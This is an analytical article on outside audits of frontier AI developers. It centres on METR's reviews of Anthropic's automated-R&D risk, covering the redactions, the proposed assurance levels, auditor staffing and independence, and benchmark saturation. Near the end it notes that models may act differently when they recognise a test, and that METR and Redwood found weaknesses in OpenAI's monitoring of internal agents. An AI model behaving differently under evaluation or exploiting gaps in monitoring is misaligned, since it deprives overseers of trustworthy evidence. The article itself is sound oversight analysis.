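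METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says they had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from the published findings that Anthropic had crossed it.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's review doesn't fully explain this statement, because Anthropic had already said in an earlier filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But the review gave investors and officials a second opinion on a number that Anthropic had been free to describe as it chose.

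### What Anthropic redacted

Readers can check little of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Under the terms in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details of bottlenecks are especially relevant because they would help readers judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

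Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's justification is stronger than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was assessing. But the redactions also benefit Anthropic commercially, and an outsider can't tell which reason explains a given redaction.

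METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know where the public argument is incomplete. But METR wrote that the public must still rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". A government examiner with the full text could check that judgment without publishing anything. Mowshowitz proposes that Congress subpoena the company.

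Anthropic also limited the scope of the study. It had planned to let METR check how the company divided computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. The chance of detection (d) is close to zero for anything the client removes from the scope, however skilled the assessor is.

### Four levels of assurance

When employers or legislators hear that outsiders have reviewed a developer, they need to know how much to trust the review. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear.

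| Level | Access and evidence | What the conclusion can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides | Mainly statements about a particular system | Best current practice; proposed minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word | A broader view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
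| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers all relevant systems and processes | Higher confidence about the whole company | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough to detect a company that is trying to deceive the auditor | No deception large enough to matter | Not yet feasible |

A hypothetical example shows why the top levels are so difficult. Suppose a developer claims that it tests every model for dangerous abilities before staff may use it. At the first level, an auditor might read the company's test report for one model and repeat some of the tests. At the second, the auditor might compare the test dates with internal release records and interview the staff involved. At the fourth, the auditor would have to show that the company had no secret models missing from those records, which would probably mean accounting for all its computing power.

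METR's October review seems to fit the first level, since it relied on a single company document. The November study had the access and interviews of the second level, but it covered only one question about one company and did not check how computing power was divided. Anthropic's embedded team could get closer to a full AAL-2 audit if it can choose its own questions.

Brundage and colleagues want a higher level to involve more than a longer visit. They would examine slow-changing matters, such as governance and safety culture, in periodic deep reviews. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and automated checks would run continuously on whatever changes from day to day. Each conclusion would list its assumptions and lapse if one stopped being true. Under that rule, METR's finding that limited abilities kept the risk low would expire when Anthropic trained a much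 stronger model.

### Few reviewers, many clients

METR does a large share of this work. It lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in pilot risk assessments, and it provides technical help to the European AI Office. If its methods overlook a problem, its reviews of several competing companies may all miss it. The few people who do this work are also attractive recruits for AI developers. During the November study, one member of METR's team was discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

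As with the Illinois audits, the work needs fewer people than the complaints about scarcity suggest. The November study took about 28 weeks of one person's work. At an assumed $10,000 a week, that is $280,000, a small sum for a frontier developer. If all six signatories of the accord had such a study every quarter, they would need about 14 full-time people in total. Each study would cover only one question, so a proper audit programme might need ten times as many. An industry this rich could still staff that programme, provided that developers don't hire the candidates before the outside reviewers can.

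Training good reviewers will take longer than paying for them. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several organisations combine their skills on one audit, and that an accreditation scheme offer separate endorsements for specialities. A biosecurity group could then examine the safeguards against biological weapons without having to understand the whole company.

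### Secrets outside the building

Developers worry that a small non-profit will be easier to steal from than they are. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In March, attackers stole a key to paid AI services and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint staff had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes no sensitive information was taken, but calls both incidents near misses.

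Developers can protect their secrets by controlling where reviewers work. The embedded team uses Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices, so fewer secrets need to leave. For the most sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest either showing it on site to only some of the auditors, under a strict confidentiality agreement, or having an AI system summarise it. The summary would need checking, since a developer's model might leave out details unfavourable to the developer. Companies already show secrets to accountants, security testers and prospective buyers, so confidentiality can justify conditions on access but not a refusal to give it.

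### Reviewers as guests

METR takes no payment from Anthropic for this work, though the company gave it free use of its models. This removes the main temptation of Gujarat's auditors, who needed factories to hire them again. But METR does need access, and Anthropic could decline any individual request. METR noted that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

So far METR has been willing to criticise the developers it reviews. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and the company still gave it much wider access from August. METR then called the company's case against misalignment inadequate in October and its public wording too reassuring in November. This record is better than cynics would predict, but it is short and comes from a period when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and had publicly committed itself to outside scrutiny. A company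 with worse results or a less patient chief executive can still end the arrangement.

A legal right to access would help auditors more than greater voluntary cooperation from developers. The Illinois law will entitle auditors to the documents they reasonably need, although the developer will still choose the auditor. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient reviewer, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and research into other ways of paying auditors. None of these measures would have forced Anthropic to restore the check on computing power, but an auditor with a legal mandate might have insisted on it.

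### Tests that models outgrow

Some of the tests that reviewers rely on are also becoming less useful. A benchmark can't distinguish between new models if they all score near 100%, and ai.rud.is notes that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability. The benchmarks behind METR's November estimate are increasingly saturated too. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a good score may be weak evidence of how they behave in actual use.

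This difficulty is a better argument for giving outsiders internal evidence that doesn't depend on a benchmark than for leaving the job to developers, whose own teams face it too. METR learned from interviews that researchers were trying far more ideas than before, because AI had made each one quicker to set up. Reviewers can also test safeguards as well as models. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI and found weaknesses in how it monitored its internal AI agents. Such weaknesses are worth fixing even if nobody can say exactly how capable the agents are.
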